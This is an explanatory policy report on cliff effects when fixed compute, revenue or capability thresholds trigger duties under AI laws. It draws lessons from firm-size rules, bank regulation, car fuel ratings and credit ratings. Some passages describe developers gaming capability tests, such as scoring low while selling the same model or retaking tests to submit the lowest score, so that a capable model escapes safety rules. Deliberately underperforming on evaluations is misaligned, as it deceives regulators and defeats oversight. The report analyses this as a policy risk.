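# Cliff effects when fixed capability thresholds are written into AI regulation

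## How fixed thresholds work in AI law and company safety policies

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use thresholds. Legislators choose a measurable property of a model or its developer, such as the amount of computation used to train the model, and set a value for it. Developers above that value have legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents within days, while those slightly below it have fewer duties or none.

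A cliff effect occurs when a small change in a measured value crosses a threshold and causes a large change in legal or commercial consequences. Finance regulators have faced this problem with credit ratings, which are agencies' graded opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many financial rules once depended on whether a rating was above a certain grade, and regulators later tried to remove ratings from those rules. Whether AI rules will have similar problems depends first on what the AI thresholds are and who sets them.

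A threshold is a rule that compares a measured value, x, with a fixed value, T. When x is at or below T, one set of duties applies. When x is above T, a heavier set applies in full, however small the excess. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, discusses thresholds as a way to decide which companies and models a policy covers, and calls them "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to state the policy's goal first, choose a measure that suits it, and keep a way to change both the measure and the threshold value later.

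### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the laws below set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs. Developers know roughly how many FLOPs they will use before training starts, because they have to secure the hardware, and a regulator can check the figure against records. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for danger, which is what lawmakers care about.

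A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, as judged by tests or expert assessment, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network or give a novice real help with a biological weapon. This is much closer to the danger but much harder to measure. The result depends on which test the evaluators choose and on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the model's best performance.

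Risk thresholds combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, contains one. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill sets no number for this, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model's mitigation is acceptable.

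Company-size thresholds measure the developer rather than the model. They are usually based on annual revenue, and some bills add spending on AI. A similar kind of threshold counts users. For example, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball sets one at 25 million monthly active users in the United States.

People who draft these documents use the labels loosely. The FRONTIER Act would require the developers it covers to identify "risk thresholds" for deciding whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", which are in effect capability thresholds. The distinction matters because the types of threshold fail in different ways. LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted a definition of covered models to track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible, among other qualities, but no single measure does well on all of these. Compute is clear but tracks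 risk loosely, while capability tracks risk more closely but is less clear. LawAI suggested using compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement, which is roughly how law and company practice now use them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the lowest compute threshold of the major regimes. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Because that phrase is hard to apply on its own, legislators added a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

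Crossing the line starts a procedure. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the argument fails, the provider must

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks,
- track and report serious incidents,
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

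These duties add to the documentation and copyright requirements that nearly all providers of general-purpose models must meet, so a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP goes from some regulation to more.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU's lower threshold and this power of direct designation are the main differences between European and American rules on which models to cover. Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms and hardware. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The power is not limited to raising the threshold.

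### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

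A developer that crosses only the compute threshold has modest duties. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

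Most of the obligations apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a company-wide plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The developer must also review the framework every year, include the results of its risk assessments in its transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and give employees an anonymous reporting channel. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

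*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies. It also claimed that no existing model came near 10^26 FLOP, which does not hold in 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, counted a handful of models over the threshold and reported that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed, it will cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, although it was meant to capture frontier models.

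The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 identified the largest developers by compute and carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment of March 2026 replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The model definition uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that the state's Department of Financial Services gains broad power to write and enforce rules.

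Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same two thresholds but also requires developers above the revenue threshold to undergo annual audits by independent third parties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties don't start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, only the European and Californian thresholds are binding.

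The three states use matching thresholds, so a developer that crosses one crosses all of them. This spares companies from tracking different thresholds, but it also means that three sets of duties begin at once. Those duties are still lighter than they might have been. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the "kill switch" requirement from California's vetoed bill, which would have obliged developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Above the state thresholds, developers mostly have to produce documents, meet deadlines and, in Illinois, undergo audits.

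### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed federal proposal, sorts developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending. Its coverage rules include no capability test. Each tier also carries the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
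| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration and a fee; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a verification body that the government licenses, with a report at least every six months |

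The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training. Developers that newly reach the large or very large tier get at least 90 days before the main duties begin, which makes the change less sudden but does not reduce what they must eventually do.

The revenue and spending tests would sort companies differently from the state laws, even among developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. One that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would be below the states' revenue line but "large" under the bill. One that earns $600 million a year and has spent $500 million on AI would be above the states' line but not "large" under the bill. This would matter a great deal if the bill passed, because it would also bar states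 from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of that clause.

One power in the bill does not depend on tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and a violation could cost up to $10 million a day. This is the closest the bill comes to a risk threshold, and an official would apply it case by case.

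Sponsors from both parties introduced HB 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same 10^26 threshold but attaches much stricter requirements to it. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers above the threshold would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

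The two bills also differ over who could change the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the figures at least every two years and could only raise them. Under the Senate bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only with a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, a threshold that can only rise will miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover. The European Commission could respond by lowering its figure, but the American officials could not.

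### Capability thresholds in company policies

Most working capability thresholds are in policies that developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish such policies. The policies use different terms but have a similar basic design. The company names a dangerous capability, describes the level at which it becomes alarming, tests its models for it, and specifies the safeguards required once a model reaches that level.

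OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI committed not to deploy one without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and it must have those safeguards during development as well.

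Anthropic's safety policy called for stricter security and deployment safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, although it had not confirmed this. It based the decision on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test score, and it left a safety margin. A statute with a numerical threshold would not provide for either on its own.

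These policies were voluntary at first. The new laws make them mandatory, but companies still write them. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must follow its framework and can face the civil penalty if it does not. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

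The EU takes a similar approach in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter agree to define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, and to decide in advance which tiers they will accept. Following the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way.

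Legislators set the compute and revenue thresholds that determine whether the state can demand a safety policy from a company. The company sets the capability thresholds inside that policy, which determine what happens to each of its models, and it has an interest in where they fall.

### Does any law turn on a test score?

None of the four enacted regimes described above (the EU, California, New York and Illinois) has a fixed evaluation score that triggers duties automatically. The EU comes closest, since benchmark results are among the Commission's criteria for designation, but the Commission weighs them alongside other evidence. The most likely reason is that no existing test is good enough to trigger legal duties on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to one proposed federal framework, arguing that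 there are no agreed evaluation methods even for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability.

The nearest thing to a score-based trigger in the United States is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had begun to consider some form of government review before release after Anthropic gave a restricted release in April to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency making the decision. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models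 to other trusted partners.

All of this is voluntary on paper, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, but practice may differ. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noting that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If companies feel unable to refuse, the United States already has a capability threshold with real consequences, and the public cannot see where it is set.

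No law sets a capability score, so no one can yet look for gaming or for several actors moving at once around such a threshold. Some state laws do set compute and revenue thresholds, but California's have been in force for less than a year, and those in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. Predictions about capability thresholds in law therefore have to rely on reasoning about incentives, on how companies have treated their own policies, and on other fields where regulators have tried something similar.

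The jump in duties at a threshold could itself change how companies behave. Brookings reports that some observers see a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53 that could lead companies to keep their training runs just under 10^26 FLOP or structure their operations to stay below $500 million in revenue. A capability score written into law could give them the same incentive, and a test result may be easier to influence than a count of training operations. If other laws, insurers and large customers adopted the same score, one new result could push them all to act on the same day, possibly when the industry was already in trouble.

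## What a cliff effect is, with a worked example

Whether a company would hold a model back to stay below a threshold depends on how much crossing it would cost and how much the extra capability is worth. Credit ratings show how abrupt the change at a threshold can be. A bond that falls from BBB- to BB+ drops one step on a rating agency's scale, but it loses investment grade, so a fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds can no longer buy it.

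The size of a cliff is how far past the threshold a company would have to go before its gains made up for the jump in cost. If that distance is a tenth of a point on a hundred-point test, the cliff hardly matters, but if it is seven points, some companies will stop short of the threshold. Economists use the term "notch" for a point where total cost jumps, and they have studied how people and firms respond to notches in taxes and regulation.

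### A developer near the line

Suppose a law attaches duties to every model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous capability. All the numbers here are illustrative. Call the model's score s and the threshold T, so T = 50. Each point is worth $4 million to the developer, so a model that scores s is worth V(s) = 4s, in millions of dollars. If the score reaches T, the developer pays K = 30, the total cost of the duties. The developer therefore keeps 4s if the score is below 50 and 4s − 30 if it is 50 or more.

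| Score | Value of the model ($m) | Cost of duties ($m) | What the developer keeps ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49.9 | 199.6 | 0 | 199.6 |
| 50 | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| 55 | 220 | 30 | 190 |
| 57.5 | 230 | 30 | 200 |
| 60 | 240 | 30 | 210 |

A developer that moves from 49.9 to 50 loses almost $30 million. At $4 million per point, it needs another 7.5 points to recover the loss. Stopping just under 50 is therefore more profitable than any score from 50 up to 57.5. A developer that could build a model scoring 56 does best to stop at 49.9, giving up about six points of capability, while one that could reach 60 does better to build the stronger model and pay the $30 million.

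The gap depends only on K divided by the value of a point, so the same law affects companies differently. For a large company that earns $20 million per point, the gap is 1.5 points. For a small company that earns $1 million per point, it is 30 points. This supports excusing small developers from the most expensive duties, as the state laws do with their revenue thresholds, although a revenue threshold is itself a notch.

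The example assumes that a developer can lower its score only by making its product worse. If it could do badly on the test and still sell the same model at the same price, staying under the threshold would cost nothing, and even a developer whose model would otherwise score 60 or 70 would do so.

### Kinks, outdated thresholds and Goodhart's law

People use "cliff" loosely for several problems with thresholds that need different remedies.

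At a kink, the rate at which cost rises changes, but the total cost does not jump. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016), a review of research on kinks and notches, describes kinks as discontinuities in the slope of the choices open to a person or firm, and notches as discontinuities in their level. Suppose the law in the example charged $2 million for each point above 50 instead of $30 million at once. Each further point would still bring in $2 million more than it cost, so the developer would have no reason to stop at 50. A charge of $5 million a point would make developers stop there, but a developer whose model accidentally reached 50.1 would lose only about $100,000, compared with almost $30 million at the notch.

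The states' compute threshold will be outdated once many models behind the frontier exceed it. Lawmakers can fix this by changing the number, but that only moves the cliff. If they raised T from 50 to 60 in the example, developers would stop just under 60 unless they could pass 67.5. Replacing the measure, the other change that Bommasani and colleagues want to keep open, helps when the old measure no longer tracks what lawmakers care about, but neither change reduces K.

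Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. This can happen without a cliff, and a cliff can exist without it. A school whose funding rises smoothly with exam results has a reason to teach to the exam, even though there is no cliff. If a developer really does hold its model at 49 to avoid a cliff, the score still describes the model accurately. The two often occur together because a cliff gives people near the line an unusually strong reason to distort the measure.

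A sharp change in duties is sometimes right. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps to make, and a model that could guide a novice through only nine of them improves enough to cover the tenth. The danger then rises sharply over a small range of capability, and the law should treat models on either side of that range very differently. In the worked example, if a model that reaches 50 adds $30 million of expected harm to other people, a K of $30 million is about right. The developers that stop at 49.9 are then those for whom the extra points are worth less than the harm.

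Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a way to set capability thresholds. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and put the threshold there. Other industries already set risk limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

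A limit on risk does not justify a cliff if danger rises smoothly with capability, because a model just above the limit is then barely more dangerous than one just below it. British nuclear regulators use two limits, treating a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, with a hundredfold range between them. For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, partly because risk estimates are still highly unreliable. They also warn that a limit may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

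### What happens when the test is noisy

The developer in the example knew exactly what score its model would get. Real scores are harder to predict because they vary with the sample of questions, the randomness in the model's answers and how well testers draw out the model's capabilities.

Suppose the measured score equals the true score s plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ points. The developer knows s but pays K only if the measured score reaches T. This happens with probability Φ((s − T)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected cost of the duties is therefore K·Φ((s − T)/σ). As s increases, this cost rises along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping at the threshold of 50.

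A little measurement noise makes the developer more cautious. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 1, a model with a true score of 49.9 has a 46% chance of measuring 50 or more, so stopping there is too risky. The developer does best to stop near 48.5, where the chance is about 7%, unless it can build a model that scores above about 55.5.

| Test noise (σ, in points) | Where the developer stops | Score it must be able to pass to carry on | Chance of error for a model truly at 47 or 53 |
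| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Just under 50 | 57.5 | 0% |
| 1 | About 48.5 | About 55.5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | About 48.2 | About 54.2 | 7% |
| 3 | Nowhere | None | 16% |

As σ grows, the incentive to stop shrinks slowly at first and then disappears at a σ of about 3. An extra point always brings in $4 million, but close to the threshold it also raises the probability of paying K. At σ = 1 this adds as much as $12 million of expected cost per point, so the developer holds back. A larger σ spreads the same $30 million over a wider range of scores, which lowers the added cost per point near the threshold. The most a point can add is K/(σ√(2π)), which is just under $4 million at σ = 3, so at that σ or above every extra point is worth having.

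This also makes the rule less accurate. At σ = 3, a model whose true capability is 47 will measure 50 or more 16% of the time, and its developer will then pay $30 million to meet duties that lawmakers did not intend for that model. A model whose true capability is 53 will measure below 50 equally often, and its developer can then release it without the safeguards. For a safety rule, the second error is usually worse.

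Noise removes the cliff only by making the rule worse at telling models apart. The σ needed to remove the incentive is about 0.4 times the gap of K divided by the value of a point, which is 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 points in the example. If lawmakers doubled the duties, they would need a test twice as noisy, and the range of scores with a high error rate would double too.

Even then it removes the cliff only before the result is known. A measured score of 50.1 still costs $30 million more than 49.9, and any insurer or customer that acts on the published number will still see a jump. A noisy test also gives developers a reason to retake it. A developer whose model is truly at 53 has a 16% chance of measuring below 50 on one attempt at σ = 3, but about a 58% chance if it could take the test five times and submit the lowest score.

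### Evidence from firms, banks and cars

The model predicts that companies will cluster just below a notch and that few will be just above it. French labour law provides a well-known test. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Collective dismissals also become more expensive.

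Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of French firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees, while American firms show no bulge below 50. French firms also tend to get stuck just below 50. Of those with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52.

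The researchers estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, no firm would choose to have between 50 and about 58 employees, although real data contain some firms in that range. The jump in cost at 50 employees is small, about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and the cost then rises by 2.3% of a wage for each additional worker. The French rule therefore combines a small notch with a kink, which makes it a less pure example of a cliff effect than people who cite it tend to suggest.

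American banks faced a similar choice after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit-card fees, report to a new consumer protection agency and form a risk committee with independent directors. Banks with more than $50 billion had heavier duties.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used regulatory filings from 2001 to 2019 to compare bank sizes before and after the Act. They found an unusual number of banks just below $10 billion only after the Act. To test whether banks just prefer round numbers, they also checked $20 billion and $40 billion, where no duties begin, and found no crowding. After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, and the cost at $50 billion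 almost disappeared. This is better evidence of cause than the French study offers, because the crowding appeared with the duties and shrank when Congress cut them.

Crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank only 0.41% of its annual profits, but this was enough to produce the behaviour. The largest bank that would shrink to avoid the cost would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets. With profits at 1.6% of assets, as in the study's sample, such a bank gives up about $1 billion in size to save roughly $700,000 a year.

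A bank would shrink to avoid such a small cost because the last few loans before it reaches its preferred size add almost nothing to profit. In the study's model, a bank is indifferent between paying and shrinking when the cost, as a share of profit, equals 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d), where d is the difference between the logarithms of its preferred size and the threshold. For a bank that prefers to be at $11 billion, d is about 0.095 and the break-even cost is roughly 0.4% of profit. The AI example assumed that every point of capability is worth $4 million. If the last few points are worth less than that, the gap would be wider than 7.5 points, and a fairly modest K could hold back a developer that would otherwise be well past the threshold.

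In two industry surveys, banks put the Act's annual cost at 9.9% and 1.8% of profits, far above the total of 0.52% that Alvero and colleagues estimated even for banks above both thresholds. Companies will probably also give a high figure if lawmakers ask them for K. In the study's simulations, the Act had a side effect that lawmakers presumably did not want. The biggest banks gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks shrank to avoid them and fewer small banks entered the market.

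The same issue arises at a lower threshold in the Community Reinvestment Act, which concerns banks' service to their local communities. Banks above $250 million in assets faced a more demanding evaluation of their lending, plus tests of their investments and services. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) presents a study of banks that slow their growth to stay just below that threshold. Regulators consider the evaluation results when a bank applies to open branches or merge, so a poor evaluation could harm a bank more than the paperwork would.

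Cars are a closer comparison to AI models than banks are, because the measured value comes from testing a product. The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies in steps: a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is untaxed, and one rated slightly lower is taxed $1,000. Fuel-economy labels round the rating to a whole number, so a tiny improvement can add a full mile per gallon to the label. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers responded to both the tax steps and the label rounding, manipulating ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the better treatment. Like AI developers, carmakers can test their products before release, and they can adjust a design before its rating counts. A bank doesn't have this kind of control, because deposits flow in and out.

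### How economists estimate bunching, and what it cannot show

Economists call crowding just on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching", and they use its size to estimate the cost of the rule. In the AI example without noise, suppose that ten models would score in each one-point band if the law did not exist. With the law, the 75 models that would have scored between 50 and 57.5 pile up just below 50. A researcher who finds 75 extra models there, and none between 50 and 57.5, divides 75 by ten and concludes that developers gave up as much as 7.5 points to avoid the duties. If a point is worth $4 million, the duties cost $30 million.

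Bunching alone gives only the ratio of the cost of the duties to the value of a point. Duties costing $60 million and a value of $8 million a point would produce the same bunch of 75 models, so the researcher needs separate evidence about what a point is worth.

The assumption of ten models per point is harder to check, since nobody can observe how models would have scored without the law. A common method is to drop the data near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest and use that curve to estimate the missing part. The French study and the bank study instead assumed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and looked for breaks in the line.

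Such assumptions greatly affect the estimate. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) showed that if researchers place no restriction on how people differ, the amount of bunching contains no information about how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates. In the AI example, if twenty models per point would have landed just above 50, the same 75 extra models would imply a gap of 3.75 points and duties of $15 million, half the earlier estimate.

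The French figure of 2.3% also depends on a number that the researchers took from earlier work, which describes how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls. With other published values, the estimated tax ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the same French rule differently, as a one-off cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees plus a payroll tax in each later period. The evidence for a spike at 49 employees is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of what the rule costs.

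Even the spike is open to dispute. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) found in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that it appears when employers declare their own size in tax documents, but not when researchers reconstruct firm size from individual social security records. They concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure they declare. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting could explain much, because French authorities threaten heavy fines and prison for it. They also found a drop at 50 in a second dataset built from worker-level records, though it was less clear.

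If firms really stay at 49 employees, the rule reduces jobs and output in France, and Garicano and colleagues put the loss at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. If many firms grow past 50 and report 49, the economic loss is smaller, but their workers miss out on protections they are legally owed. An AI developer could likewise keep a model below a capability threshold or only make it appear to be below. A chart of test scores would look the same in both cases, but in the second a model with the regulated capability would escape the safety rule.

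A smooth chart doesn't prove that a threshold has no effect either. Studies of firms in Italy, Portugal and India found slower growth just below legal thresholds but little visible bunching, possibly because of uneven enforcement or poor employment data. Garicano and colleagues showed in their model that a large enough error in the recorded number of workers makes the effect almost impossible to see. Such errors only hide what companies did, unlike the noise in a regulator's test discussed above, which changes companies' incentives.

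Bunching also doesn't measure a rule's benefits, only what companies will give up to avoid the rule. The method needs many cases. The bank study used about 40,000 quarterly observations, while California's SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies. With so few companies, a chart of training runs or test scores would not show bunching reliably for years. Evidence that a developer had deliberately stayed below a threshold would have to come from its internal documents, training records or employees.

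## Credit ratings as legal triggers, and what happened at the boundary

Bond markets offer better evidence than AI does on how people behave near a legal threshold, because they have thousands of issuers and decades of price data. Starting in the 1930s, financial regulators wrote private agencies' credit ratings into law.

### How private opinions became law

John Moody published the first ratings of railroad bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in a printed manual. His scale ran from Aaa at the top through Aa, A, Baa and Ba down to C. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the other two large agencies, write the same grades as AAA, AA, A, BBB and BB. For two decades the ratings had no legal force, and investors could ignore them.

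In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of US national banks, ruled that banks could value bonds rated Baa or higher at cost but had to write down part of the value of lower-rated ones. *Costs of Rating-Contingent Regulation* (Bernstein, 2017) traces the investment-grade threshold to a stricter ruling of 15 February 1936, which stopped banks in the Federal Reserve System from buying "speculative" securities, as judged by at least two of the four rating manuals then on sale. About half of the bonds traded on the New York Stock Exchange became ineligible, though banks did not have to sell the bonds they already held.

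The Comptroller did not make clear which ratings counted as "speculative". Moody's took the term to mean Ba or lower, while the *American Banker* newspaper put the cut-off at A. The Comptroller dropped the explicit reference to ratings in 1938, but a researcher writing that year found that federal and most state bank supervisors still accepted nothing below Baa.

Insurance regulators also tied capital requirements to ratings, and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. Regulators had given third-party judgments "the force of law", according to a history from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

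Regulators then had to decide whose ratings counted, since a firm could otherwise set up its own agency to give it better ratings. On 26 June 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on how much capital securities dealers must hold. The rule discounted the value of each bond according to its rating, and it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC gave this status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch without publishing specific criteria. According to *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014), the SEC admitted only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and all four were absorbed through mergers.

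Other regulators adopted the SEC's category, and the number of rules that used ratings grew quickly. The SEC required money-market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, to buy only short-term debt in the top two rating categories. Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, let banks calculate their minimum capital from agency ratings. By 2010, the Federal Reserve had counted more than 46 US regulations that referred to ratings.

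Private contracts copied the regulatory thresholds. Many pension and mutual funds promised in their charters to hold few or no bonds below investment grade, and the main bond indices excluded them. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Impact Assessment* (2011) that such clauses gave clients a simple, transparent way to limit a fund manager's risk-taking. But when contracts repeat a legal threshold, crossing it becomes more expensive, even if the law never changes.

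### What crossing each threshold changed

Basel II's standardised approach shows how large the jumps could be. A bank multiplied an asset's value by a risk weight that depended on its rating, then had to fund at least 8% of the result with capital, which is money that can absorb losses. The table shows the requirement for a $100 million holding of securitised debt, which pays out from a pool of loans or bonds.

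| Rating | Risk weight | Capital required on $100m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6m |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4m |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | $8m |
| BB+ to BB− | 350% | $28m |
| B+ or lower | None; the bank deducts the holding from its capital | Up to $100m |

A one-step downgrade from BBB− to BB+ raised the capital requirement from $8 million to $28 million. US life insurers similarly had to hold more than three times as much capital against a BB bond as against a BBB bond.

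Under these capital rules, a downgrade from AAA to AA+ did not raise the capital requirement. The AAA threshold mattered mainly because of contracts and custom. The clearest case is the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a company that buys a pool of debt and pays for it by selling layers of notes, called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so their notes are the safest. CDO prospectuses typically stated that the sale would go ahead only if named agencies gave each tranche a minimum rating, usually AAA for the top tranche.

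### Mechanical reliance and the "regulatory license"

A bank relies mechanically on credit ratings when it buys a bond because the bond's rating satisfies a rule, without assessing the borrower itself. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned about this after the 2008 crisis. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) argued that official use of ratings had weakened the ability of banks and investors to judge credit risk themselves.

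De Pascalis (2016), in *Investors’ and Market Participants’ Over-Reliance on External Credit Ratings*, distinguishes two types of investor who rely too much on ratings, the lax and the ignorant. A lax investor could assess the bond but doesn't bother, because the rating already satisfies the regulator. An ignorant investor doesn't understand the product well enough to assess it, a common problem with complicated securities such as CDOs. More information would help the ignorant investor but do little for the lax one.

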